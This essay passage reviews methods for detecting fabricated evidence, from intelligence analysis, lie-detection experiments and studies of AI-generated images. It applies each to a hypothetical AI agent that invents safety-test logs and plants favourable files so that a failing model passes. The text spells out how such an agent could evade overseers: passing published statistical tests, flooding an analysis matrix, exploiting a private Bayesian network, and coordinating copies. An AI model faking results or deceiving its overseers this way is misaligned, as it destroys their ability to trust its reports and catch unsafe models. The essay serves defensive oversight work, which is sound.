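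Excessive regularity is the easiest clue to remove. Once someone publishes a statistical test for it, a forger can run the test before submitting the data and adjust the numbers until they pass. Removing an internal contradiction takes more work, because the forger has to anticipate what the investigator can measure. North Korea, for example, would have needed to know what a laboratory could learn from a wipe of a cabinet. An AI agent would find it easier to remove contradictions from a digital folder, where it can run the same checks as the overseer.

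Records outside the forger's control are the hardest to falsify, but they may not settle whether evidence was fabricated. If Iraq had bought the right types of medium in half-kilogram packages, Oxoid's records would still have shown the sales, but inspectors would have had to add up many ordinary orders to notice anything suspicious. The cloud provider's bill in the safety test has a similar weakness because it doesn't show which trials the machines ran.

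Jones's advice to get more detail from each channel is also less useful when the whole channel is digital. The isotopes were informative because changing them would have taken a lot of physical work. If the overseer asks the agent for the processor's temperature during every trial, the agent can invent those numbers too, unless a separate device records them.

### Deceptions that do not need to be consistent

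In the examples so far, the forger has had to keep the fabricated evidence consistent, but *Inconsistency in Deception for Defense* (Neagoe and Bishop, 2006) challenges the assumption that a deception must be consistent to work. Most people who defend computers by giving intruders false information try to build a complete fictional system. For example, if an intruder orders the computer to delete a file, the computer can report that it has done so but keep the file. It must then hide the file from every command that might reveal it, which is difficult.

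In slides on the same idea, Bishop and Neagoe (2008) propose that defenders not worry about contradictions in what the system reports. One command might report that a file is gone while another still lists it, or the same command might give different answers at different times. The intruder can't be sure that this is deception, since the computer may be faulty. Even an intruder who suspects deception still has to work out which answers are true. The purpose is to waste the intruder's time, and contradictions can do that as well as a coherent story can. Bishop and Neagoe leave testing how easily an intruder could see through the method to future work.

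Finding a contradiction can show that a story is false without revealing what happened. UNSCOM's inspectors knew that Iraq was hiding something, but it took them four years to get an admission about biological weapons. UNSCOM complained in April 1995 that Iraq's frequently changing accounts had forced it into longer investigations, though Iraq may not have intended that effect. The contradictions in North Korea's account came to light within months, but the amount of plutonium remained unknown for decades.

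Whether an AI agent needs a consistent story to get its report accepted depends on what the company does when it can't resolve a contradiction. Suppose the log shows two trials in which the model switched off the monitor, the plot shows three, and an error file suggests there were more. An overseer who has seen many untidy but honest folders may blame a bug and approve the report. If the company approves every report that nobody can prove false, the agent can succeed just by causing confusion. But confusion only delays the decision if the company withholds approval until someone has repeated some of the trials on a separate machine.

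## Experiments on structured analytic techniques

An overseer whose folder contains contradictory evidence has to weigh several explanations at once. Heuer thought people did this badly in their heads, so he designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to help them do it on paper. ACH is one of the best-known structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures meant to reduce bias in an analyst's judgment.

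After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false intelligence about Iraq, a 2004 US law made structured analytic techniques compulsory in intelligence work. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) complain in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that agencies adopted most of these techniques because they looked sensible, with little effort to find out whether they worked.

### How ACH works

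The standard version has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Remove items that don't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Add up the evidence against each hypothesis and provisionally prefer the one with the least.
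6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items that might have another interpretation.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is compared with the others.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion.

The ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), but in step 5 the analyst adds up only the negative ones. The reasoning is that evidence that fits a favourite hypothesis often fits its rivals too. A tidy log, for example, could come from an honest agent or a careful forger. Evidence that contradicts a hypothesis seems more informative. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar point about science: one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

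Mandel and colleagues think ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against a hypothesis misuses Popper. Intelligence analysts usually ask about particular events, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single item of evidence rarely settles these questions. The rule also discards information. Suppose four items strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has almost no support and one mild contradiction. ACH ranks B higher, because B scores −1 and A scores −2.

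The totals also depend on how freely an analyst uses the harsher rating, −2. Three analysts might agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more heavily against B. All three give A a total of −5. For B, an analyst who uses −2 readily gets −6, one who uses it for two of the three items gets −5, and one who saves it for extreme cases gets −3. The first analyst therefore favors A, the second ranks the two equally, and the third favors B.

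### A matrix that a deceiver can fill

Suppose the model really switches off its monitor too often in the 500-trial safety test, so it should fail. The overseer starts with four honest items of evidence. The agent then adds four items drawn from an invented log.

| Evidence | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's short test found the monitor off in 3 of 50 trials | Against | Fits |
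| The monitor's record on a separate server has unexplained gaps | Against | Fits |
| The previous version of the model failed the same test | Against | Fits |
| The model says in interviews that it would never do this | Fits | Against |
| **Items against, honest evidence only** | **3** | **1** |
| Log showing 2 failures in 500 trials | Fits | Against |
| Plot of the results | Fits | Against |
| Written summary | Fits | Against |
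| Favourable review by a second AI | Fits | Against |
| **Items against, all evidence** | **3** | **5** |

On the honest evidence, ACH correctly prefers "fails". The planted items reverse the ranking without removing or altering anything the overseer already had.

The later checks in the procedure might not catch this. Step 4 keeps the planted items because they distinguish sharply between the two hypotheses. In step 6, an overseer who doubts the log and removes it still gets a score of 4 to 3 in favour of passing. Removing any two of the planted items only produces a tie. The overseer has to doubt the four items as a group, which is easier after noticing that they all came from one log. If the overseer counts them as a single item, "fails" has two items against it and "passes" has three, so "fails", the correct answer, wins again.

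Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that ACH gives no guidance on how to treat evidence that is not independent. They cite an experiment they ran with Irwin in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate evidence. The tendency was stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An overseer may therefore need an explicit rule for merging rows that contain overlapping evidence, because noticing the overlap may not be enough.

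Pope, Jøsang and McAnally argue in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis* that removing weak evidence can also help a deceiver. A deceiver will probably focus on faking or hiding the strongest indicators, so the faint signs that analysts discard may be the ones the deceiver could not control. ACH might remove ten small oddities in a folder because each is only 1.3 times as probable with an invented log as with a real one. If the oddities were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the log was invented by about 14.

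### A hypothesis that always wins

An overseer could try to fix this by adding deception to the list of hypotheses, but that hypothesis would win because none of the evidence would count against it. Suppose the overseer adds a third column, "the model fails and the agent has arranged the evidence to hide it", and keeps the second for a model that fails without any deception. The third hypothesis fits the four planted items, since the agent made them to mislead. It also fits the three honest items against passing, which the agent failed to suppress, and the model's assurances in the interviews, which might be part of the plan.

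The deception hypothesis would also rank first if the agent were honest and the model had passed. Any favourable item could have been planted, and any unfavourable one could be a slip by the agent, so no evidence counts against the hypothesis. "Passes" would probably have at least one item against it, such as an unexplained crash. Since the deception hypothesis scores zero inconsistencies whatever the evidence, its rank in the matrix is no reason to believe it. The CIA officers who distrusted Yuri Nosenko had a hypothesis of this kind.

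Bayes' theorem deals with this partly by including the prior probability, which ACH's count leaves out. If the overseer thinks 5% of such reports are fabricated, and a forger would be as likely as an honest agent to produce this folder, then reading the folder leaves the probability of fabrication at 5%.

A hypothesis also has to divide its probability among all the outcomes it allows. If the trials took place, a cloud provider's bill for about eighty hours is nearly certain, say 98%. A vague hypothesis of deception allows for either that bill or one for fewer hours, and might give each a 50% chance. A bill for the full eighty hours then favours the honest explanation by almost 2 to 1, although an analyst using ACH would mark it as consistent with both.

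The overseer can learn more by replacing the vague suspicion with a specific claim, such as "the agent ran no trials and wrote the log itself". If the claim is true, the chance of a short bill might be 70%; the other 30% allows for an agent that kept the machines busy as a disguise. If it is false, the chance of a short bill might be 2%. If the overseer starts with a 5% probability that the log was invented, a short bill raises it to 65% and a full bill lowers it to 1.6%. These percentages are guesses, but the bill can now count as evidence against the claim as well as for it.

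### Effects on bias

Heuer designed ACH mainly to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Robert Folker of the US Air Force ran the first trial. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found ACH had a significant advantage over less formal methods. But Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, call the results mixed, because ACH helped analysts solve only one of the two test problems.

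Cheikes and colleagues ran their own trial, later published in a journal as Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008). They gave 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had experience as intelligence analysts, 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The researchers randomly assigned 12 participants to use ACH after a short tutorial and the other 12 to work without it.

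The evidence came in four rounds of 15 items. Early rounds favoured two explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, or the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others. Later rounds included evidence against both, which left a third explanation, a spark caused by friction, with the least evidence against it. After each round, participants divided 100 points among the three explanations. This let the researchers see whether people rated new evidence more favourably when it supported an explanation they already preferred.

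Confidence in an explanation correlated with the rating of the next round's evidence both with ACH (0.28) and without it (0.36), and the difference could easily be chance. Among people with no analysis experience, the correlation was much lower with ACH (0.19 against 0.77), but only seven of them used ACH and five did not. Among experienced analysts, ACH made no reliable difference. The groups with and without ACH both ended up most confident that the crewman had rammed the bags too hard, so ACH did not do much to change first impressions either.

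Participants misread which way a piece of evidence pointed in only 14 of the 984 ratings where the researchers thought the direction was clear, but they gave less weight to evidence against their favourite explanation. Cheikes and colleagues describe an older study by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner that found the same habit in army analysts predicting an enemy's route of attack. Those analysts usually recognised contradictory reports, but sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception. This gives some experimental support to Heuer's worry that a suspicious analyst may reject the true evidence.

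Whitesmith (2019) later tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff, and found that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. The possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced people's judgements of credibility more than any other factor. So people think about deception without much prompting, but this doesn't show that they can tell which sources are deceptive.

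In some experiments, participants had little bias for ACH to remove. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), people judging a criminal case favoured evidence of innocence whether or not they used ACH, and those told to use it seem not to have applied it properly. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* summarises two experiments that Dhami and four co-authors published in 2024. In one, with 161 participants, the usual layout of the matrix did not reduce confirmation bias, but putting the hypotheses in rows instead of columns did. In the other, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias in the first place.

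### Effects on accuracy

To measure accuracy, Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a known answer. The analysts had 14 months of experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn ACH beforehand and use it. The other half could use any approach and learned ACH afterwards.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, which of 12 characteristics the man had, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

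*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of the same 50 people. The table combines results from both papers.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
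| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of each clue | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random answers would have been off by 33 points on average, so both groups did only slightly better than chance. The ACH group's error was larger, but chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in seven, so the results don't show that ACH makes people less accurate. A large benefit on this kind of problem is unlikely, given these results.

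ACH did the clearest harm to the use of prior probabilities, for which it has no step. Without the population shares, the evidence narrowly favours the Acanda, the rarest tribe, with 5% of the population. Someone who judged an accusation of fabrication only by how well it fitted the folder would make the same mistake, because they would ignore how likely fabrication was to begin with.

ACH's clearest benefit was to make people much better at judging which clues were useful, but it did not make their probabilities more accurate. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH focuses analysts on one item of evidence at a time, and that analysts then combine the items with a crude sum. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative.

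Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers helped more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to total 100% and then averaged all 50 sets, the error fell from 23 points to 9. Much of this drop came from smoothing out extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random numbers. An overseer could easily ask two colleagues for separate estimates and average the three, but this would not help much if all three people had relied on the same invented log.

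### Effects on consistency

ACH didn't make the analysts more accurate, and the written work of all 50 suggests that it didn't make their reasoning more orderly either. Only 1 of the 25 analysts using ACH applied the rating scale consistently from item to item, compared with 4 of the 9 others for whom Dhami and colleagues could check this. Of the 25 using ACH, 16 reached a final conclusion that matched their own matrix. In the other group, all 16 analysts who had used some kind of scoring reached conclusions that matched their working.

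Most analysts also ignored ACH's defining rule, which is to rely solely on evidence against each hypothesis. Only five of the 25 followed it, while 19 combined the evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues think combining the two was an improvement because it discards less information. However, it means the experiment tested ACH as newly trained people use it rather than as Heuer wrote it.

Karvetski and Mandel tested another kind of consistency, whether people give the same answer to equivalent problems. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and two informants, with ratings for how reliable each informant was and how credible the information seemed. The cases came in three pairs, and the second case in each pair reversed every claim in the first,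 so a consistent person would swap the two probabilities.

People who used ACH were off by 22 points on average and those who did not by 18, a small difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH made no significant difference to whether people's probabilities added up to 100%, followed from their own estimates of the informants' reliability, or agreed with their final choice between the two hypotheses.

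In their ACH matrices, participants also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they thought had a 50% chance of being true should not have favoured either hypothesis, but on average it had about 30% of the effect of a claim they considered certain. Karvetski and Mandel warn that three informants whose claims are this uncertain might therefore cancel out one completely reliable informant who said the opposite. They did not collect these ratings from people working without ACH, who may have had the same problem. If overseers behave similarly, an agent could offset a strong external check by adding a few uninformative files.

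None of these three experiments included someone who chose the evidence to mislead the participants. In the tribes problem, the prisoner had taken a truth serum, which ruled out deception. Most of the evidence about the battleship was reliable, and the participants in the graffiti study knew that the informants had not spoken to each other. So the experiments show how ACH performs under ordinary uncertainty, and a deceiver would probably make the task harder.

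### Versions designed for deception

In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) modify ACH to deal with deception. They worry that the ordinary version can make analysts easier to deceive because it encourages them to ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence. They want analysts to estimate a likelihood ratio instead, which also requires asking how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false.

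In their example, analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and treat it as a sign of uranium enrichment. But companies also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, so in a country with many pipelines analysts might well detect it even if nobody is enriching uranium. The government could also release the gas to make its neighbours think it has a weapons programme. An analyst who asks only whether krypton fits the enrichment hypothesis will miss both possibilities.

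Their process, ACH-CD (for "counter-deception"), starts with a list of hypotheses that includes specific deceptions and a category for anything else. Analysts estimate both probabilities in the ratio for each item of evidence. A computer then builds a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events affect the probability of others, and updates every hypothesis as the evidence comes in. It also lists the observations that would change the result most, so analysts know what to look for next.

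The process distinguishes coordinated deception from a local fault, such as a broken sensor or an informant who lies for money. A single false report may look the same in either case, but coordinated deception should produce a consistent pattern across many sources, which local faults are unlikely to do. The same reasoning would apply if an overseer found several errors that all made the model look safer.

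Stech and Elsässer illustrate the process with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to invade Midway Island and destroy what remained of the US Pacific Fleet. American codebreakers had reconstructed over 90% of the plan, and false radio traffic suggested that the American aircraft carriers were still in the south-west Pacific. But the carriers were waiting near Midway, where they sank four Japanese carriers.

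The network starts with a 70% probability that the Americans would be surprised and then send their carriers to retake the island, and a 9% probability of an ambush. Some of the evidence concerns things the Japanese did not see, such as the American carriers themselves. Radio traffic suggested the carriers were in the South Pacific, but nobody had sighted them there after 17 May. With the evidence available in April, the probability of an ambush is 10%. It rises to 70% in May and 98% by 3 June, the day before the battle.

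A simple count of the evidence would have been much less decisive. In Stech and Elsässer's ordinary ACH matrix, 9 of the 18 items counted against the response Japan expected, 7 against an ambush and 6 against the Americans staying away. By Heuer's rule, Japan should have expected them to stay away. In the revised matrix, the ambush had the fewest items against it, but only narrowly, with 7 compared to 8 and 9 for the other two hypotheses.

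The 98% therefore comes mostly from the probabilities in the network, which Stech and Elsässer chose 62 years after the battle. To get from 9% to 98%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 500. Eighteen independent items could do that if each were only about 1.4 times as probable with an ambush as without one. Someone who knows how the battle ended could easily overestimate each ratio by that much without noticing. The example shows that the method can represent a deception, but it isn't evidence that a Japanese analyst would have found this one.

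Their suggestion for a practical test is more convincing. If Japan had feigned an attack towards New Guinea or Australia in late May, the American response might have revealed that the carriers had left. That response would have been an external check on the radio traffic.

*Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) found that Bayesian networks performed better when they included negative evidence (things that were not found) as well as positive observations. Suppose 95% of real 500-trial runs leave at least one crash report, and 40% of invented runs include one because some forgers remember to fake it. Finding a crash report is then weak evidence that the run is real, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 to 1. Finding none is stronger evidence that the run is invented, because 60% of invented runs lack a crash report and only 5% of real ones do, a ratio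 of 12 to 1. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a missing file is left out of the matrix unless the overseer thinks to add a row for it.

Neither result comes from people facing an active deceiver. Stech and Elsässer worked backwards from a known deception, and McNaught's finding is about how well the networks performed. Stech and Elsässer point out that a deceiver can use their software to work out which observations to hide and which to fake. An AI agent with access to an overseer's network could do the same, so the overseer would need to keep the network and its probabilities private.

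### The case for keeping a record

Defenders of structured techniques can argue that they make an analyst's reasoning easier to inspect than a hunch, whether or not they improve accuracy. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends ACH for controversial questions partly because it leaves an "audit trail" of what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), which reproduces part of a handbook on the subject, adds that writing out each step lets colleagues share, build on and criticise an analyst's thinking.

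They can also object that the trials were short and artificial. The British analysts had half a day of training, and the battleship study took participants two hours or less. Real analysts may spend months on a problem, often in groups, and seldom receive exact percentages or a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues accept that their task was unrealistic but see no reason why ACH should work better on harder problems when it did not help with an easy one. That is a fair reply about accuracy, but it doesn't rule out benefits from longer practice or team discussion. There is little evidence on teams. Dhami and colleagues review one small study of nine three-person groups, in which confirmation bias persisted in every group. All the groups used ACH, so the study had no comparison group.

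Nine analysts reached conclusions that did not match their matrices, which is evidence against the idea that a matrix shows how someone reached a judgment. But Dhami and colleagues could find those mismatches only because the analysts had written down their working, so the record did help someone else catch mistakes.

In the safety test, a matrix would be more useful to a reviewer if it had a column listing who could have written or altered each item. The reviewer could then merge the rows that list the agent, even if the overseer had counted them separately.

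## Experiments on consistency as a sign of lying

A matrix can only organise the evidence an overseer already has. To get more, the overseer could question the agent about its report, as police question a suspect, and check whether its answers are consistent. Psychologists have run many experiments on how well this works with people.

### Judging statements without other evidence

In the usual experiment, half the statements are lies, and people judge each one from a recording or transcript alone. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 such studies in 2006, with 24,483 people judging. According to Graham's *Deception detection research*, the people judging were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Police officers did no better than students, and it hardly mattered whether people read, heard or watched the statements.

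One objection is that participants lie half-heartedly when an experimenter tells them to. The psychologist Timothy Levine therefore gave students a chance to cheat in a quiz for money and then asked whether they had. Of the 126 students in the first version, 30 cheated and 18 of them denied it. People who watched recordings of the interviews correctly judged 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones. Levine found that people mostly judge by a speaker's overall manner, and that some speakers seem honest whether or not they are.

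Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, argues that people tend to believe what others tell them, and that this habit usually serves them well. It works because most statements are honest. Levine and Hee Sun Park express the effect as a formula:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) reviews research in which untrained people recognised 58% of honest statements and 49% of lies. If an overseer with these abilities read 1,000 reports, 10 of them fabricated, they would flag about 5 of the fabricated reports and 416 of the honest ones. An overseer who approved all 1,000 would judge 99% of them correctly but miss all 10 fabrications.

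The theory therefore predicts that when lies are rare, people who tend to believe others will judge most statements correctly but miss most of the lies. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* reports three experiments by Levine, Clare and colleagues that support the formula. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of honest statements, both for people who asked the questions and for those who only watched.

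Training people to spot signs of lying makes them more suspicious without making them much more accurate. It raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% but lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%. Among the 1,000 reports, these changes would catch fewer than one extra fabrication on average and cause about 20 more false alarms.

### Why liars can be as consistent as honest people

Many professionals treat consistency as a sign of honesty. In *How Dutch legal professionals assess statement credibility* (2026), 66% of the 79 people surveyed named it as something they look for. But the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall pointed out that liars also know that consistency seems honest, so they prepare a story and repeat it carefully. Honest people usually prepare less. They reconstruct the event from memory each time, so they leave out some details and add others.

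Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson tested this idea with ten pairs of people who had eaten lunch together and ten pairs who had invented the lunch as an alibi. The researchers interrogated each person twice. Members of the lying pairs agreed with each other more than members of the honest pairs did, and individual liars were as consistent over time as honest people. An earlier experiment by Wagenaar and Dalderop, in which six pairs visited a zoo and six only pretended to, also found more agreement within the lying pairs.

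Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson asked 120 students to judge pairs of suspects. The students most often justified their verdicts by how well the two members of a pair agreed, but their accuracy was modest. Students who received more statements did no better than those who received fewer.

Honest witnesses can disagree widely. In *Consistency amongst pairs*, researchers questioned pairs of children who had attended the same science event, and between 32% and 55% of the details came from only one child in the pair. *Come lie with me*, a thesis, found that both honest and lying pairs agreed less about details that were easy to overlook, but agreement fell much more among honest pairs. An investigator who treats every small disagreement as suspicious could therefore accuse more honest people than liars.

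Liars aren't always consistent, however. In several experiments with children and young teenagers, lying pairs agreed less than honest ones, perhaps because children are worse at coordinating a story. Honest people's accounts may also vary less when they have time to prepare.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The table shows the paper's estimates of how much more consistent honest people were than liars, in standard deviations. If consistency scores follow a bell curve, each estimate can be converted into the probability that a randomly chosen honest account is more consistent than a randomly chosen lie.

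| What the researchers compared | Difference | Chance that the honest account is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's statements at different times | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by members of a group | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The result for details within one statement is fragile and comes mainly from rare contradictions, and the result for groups could easily be due to chance. Only one of the four checks compares statements with outside evidence, and it is the only one that separates liars from honest people well.

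### Asking questions the liars did not expect

Liars can prepare answers only to the questions they expect. Vrij (2015), in *Deception Detection*, describes an experiment with pairs who had either visited a restaurant together or invented the visit. Interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Answers to expected questions, such as what they had done in the restaurant, did not distinguish the liars from the honest pairs. The interviewers then asked each person to sketch the layout of the restaurant. Honest pairs drew more similar sketches, and this similarity alone was enough to classify 80% of the pairs correctly.

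Both people in an honest pair could remember the same room, but the liars had to invent one without consulting each other. The method therefore works best on details that honest people would have noticed and liars would not have discussed. If a detail is too minor, honest people may disagree as well.

The timing of the questions also matters. In two studies, interviewers questioned people three times in quick succession, and liars were as consistent as honest people, even on unexpected questions. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* that this happened because the repeated questions were unexpected only in the first interview and because the liars had little time to forget their answers.

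In an earlier experiment, Masip and colleagues tried to make it hard for liars to repeat a story. Twenty-four participants committed a mock crime, and another 24 did harmless tasks. The guilty participants could ask the experimenter about those tasks to prepare an alibi. Interviewers asked everyone 16 specific questions, such as how many chairs were in the office, and pressed them to answer quickly. A week later, they asked the same questions in a surprise interview.

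A statistical model using only consistency between the two interviews classified 69% of the suspects correctly. A model using evasive answers, such as "I don't remember", classified 87% correctly, and one using both clues classified 94% correctly. The interviewers had been right only 54% of the time. In the 2018 study, 475 students and 142 police officers judged transcripts of these interviews. Their accuracy ranged from about 60% to over 90% depending on which clues they used, and combining consistency with evasive answers again worked best.

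These figures may be too optimistic for other settings. Levine shows that most individual studies find some clue that distinguishes lies from truths, but the effect tends to shrink as evidence accumulates. For example, vocal pitch differed between lies and truths by 2.26 standard deviations in a 1981 review, but by only 0.21 in a larger one in 2003. Levine blames overfitting, where a formula chosen because it best fits one set of data does worse on new data. Masip and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each suspect with a model fitted to the others. But all 48 suspects had the same alibi and answered the same questions, and the students and police officers judged the same interviews.

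Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that questioning works better than watching for signs of nervousness. Levine describes a trial at international airports in which security agents screened mock passengers. Agents trained to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while agents trained to question passengers about their accounts caught about two-thirds.

### Withholding evidence until the suspect has answered

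Interviewers who have outside evidence can use it to create contradictions. In a technique called strategic use of evidence, the interviewer first asks for a full account, then asks specific questions that cover any innocent explanation for the evidence, and only then reveals it. A guilty suspect who doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has often avoids or denies incriminating facts, while an innocent one usually mentions them.

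Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested consistency as a sign of lying in 2005 with a mock theft from a briefcase. Innocent participants had moved the briefcase while looking for a film in a shop, so both they and the thieves had left fingerprints on it. When interviewers revealed the fingerprints at the start, liars could fit their story to the evidence and were as consistent with it as honest people. When interviewers waited to reveal them, liars contradicted the evidence more often.

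In a 2006 experiment at a Swedish police academy, Hartwig and colleagues trained 41 recruits in the technique and left another 41 untrained. Vrij reports that the trained recruits judged 85.4% of suspects correctly (35 of 41), compared with 56.1% (23 of 41) for the untrained recruits.

Revealing the evidence in stages can work better still. An interviewer might first say that the police have information about a visit to the central station, and only later mention video of the suspect collecting a package there. A liar who changes the story to fit each new fact may contradict an earlier answer. Specific questions also matter, because a liar asked only what happened can leave out the awkward part.

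The technique works only with reliable evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. Most of the experiments used students who had nothing serious to lose, so experienced criminals might be better at guessing what the police know.

### How people discover real lies

Park and colleagues (2002) asked 202 American students to recall a lie someone had told them and how they had found out. Graham gives the results:

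| Method of discovery | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Information from a third party | 32% |
| A combination of methods | 31% |
| Physical evidence | 18% |
| Confession | 14% |
| The liar's behaviour | 2% |

The students had discovered only three of the lies as they were told, from the liar's words or manner alone. At least 59% of the lies took more than a day to discover. Jaume Masip and Carmen Herrero found a similar pattern among 22 police officers and 22 other people in Spain, although both groups had said beforehand that the best way to detect lies was from behaviour.

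The students were not a representative sample, and they could only recall lies they had discovered, so lies that left no witnesses or physical evidence are probably missing from the results. The wording of the question also matters. Novotny, Carr and colleagues, in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, asked some students how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one. The liar's behaviour was mentioned by 1.3% of the first group and 43.4% of the second. The researchers conclude that behaviour often prompts people to look for harder evidence. This is plausible, but some of the suspicions may have been wrong.

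An overseer could treat an odd answer from an AI agent in the same way, as a reason to check the cloud provider's bill or repeat some trials. Asking the agent whether it invented anything also takes little effort. In Levine's quiz, 12 of the 30 cheaters confessed when asked. But an AI might agree with an accusation to please the accuser, so the overseer should check a confession too.

### Which findings could apply to an AI

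The idea that honest accounts vary more than lies depends on people reconstructing events from memory. An AI agent that can reread its log will give the same figures each time, whether the log is real or invented. An agent that has lost access to its files may give inconsistent answers even if it did the work honestly.

Unexpected questions work on people partly because inventing an answer takes effort, but an AI can write a plausible answer to almost any question in seconds. As with the separated provers, questioning two copies in isolation can't expose them if they share a complete invented log. Even when the log lacks a detail, copies of one model may invent the same answer because they tend to make the same guesses. The 80% detection rate for sketches by the restaurant pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on copies of an AI.

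Evasive answers may also be a weaker clue to lying in an AI than in a human. An AI trained to be helpful might invent an answer where a human liar would claim to have forgotten, and an honest agent might reply that nobody recorded the detail.

Unlike police, the overseer can ask the same question several times and have it be unexpected each time. This requires the company to have saved the agent's complete state when it finished the work, so that the overseer can restart the agent from that point before each questioning. Conflicting answers would show that the agent was guessing, but they wouldn't prove that it had invented the trials, since an honest agent may also guess at details it didn't record.

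Withholding evidence seems the most likely of these methods to work on an AI, because it depends on what the agent knows and not on how well it remembers. Suppose the agent claims to have run the 500 ten-minute trials one after another over 90 hours. The company's records show that the machine was off for six of those hours, which the agent doesn't know. The remaining 84 hours are just enough for the trials. The overseer asks for each trial's starting time before mentioning the outage. If the agent invented the times and spread them evenly, about 33 trials would fall during the outage. If the overseer had mentioned the outage first, the agent could have left a gap for it.

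This works only if the agent can't learn about the outage from the company's records or elsewhere. An AI trained on published research may also know that interviewers withhold evidence, and could say that its times are approximate. If copies of the agent share notes, a copy that learns about the outage can warn the others, so the overseer would need a different undisclosed fact for the next interview.

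## Experiments with evidence made by AI

The experiments on lying all used human liars. More recently, researchers have tested how well people and AI systems judge photographs, documents and answers produced by an AI. Most of these tests present one item at a time, so the fabricator doesn't have to keep a set of items consistent, but the judge has nothing to compare the item to.

### Generated photographs

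Many small legal disputes depend on a photograph of a damaged parcel or a scratched car. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether people can tell such photographs from AI-generated ones. The study used 200 real photographs in ten categories, including spoiled food, car damage and receipts. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators each made a picture from the description, producing 1,200 fakes. The 136 participants had no forensic training. Each judged 10 real and 10 generated images, knowing that some were fake, and could answer "unsure".

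Leaving out "unsure" answers, the human participants were right 64.8% of the time. They judged 35% of the fakes to be real and 36% of the real photographs to be fake. Their accuracy depended heavily on which generator had made the image, and so did the accuracy of four AI models given the same test.

| Image generator | Fakes that people detected | Fakes that AI models detected (average) |
|---|---|---|
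| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

Tan and colleagues describe the human results for Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image as indistinguishable from chance, which slightly understates how well participants did. Participants called 36% of real photographs fake, and they were about 1.35 times as likely to call an image from Gemini-3-Pro-Image fake. A verdict of "fake" is still very weak evidence, enough to move someone from even odds to about 58% confidence that an image is fake.

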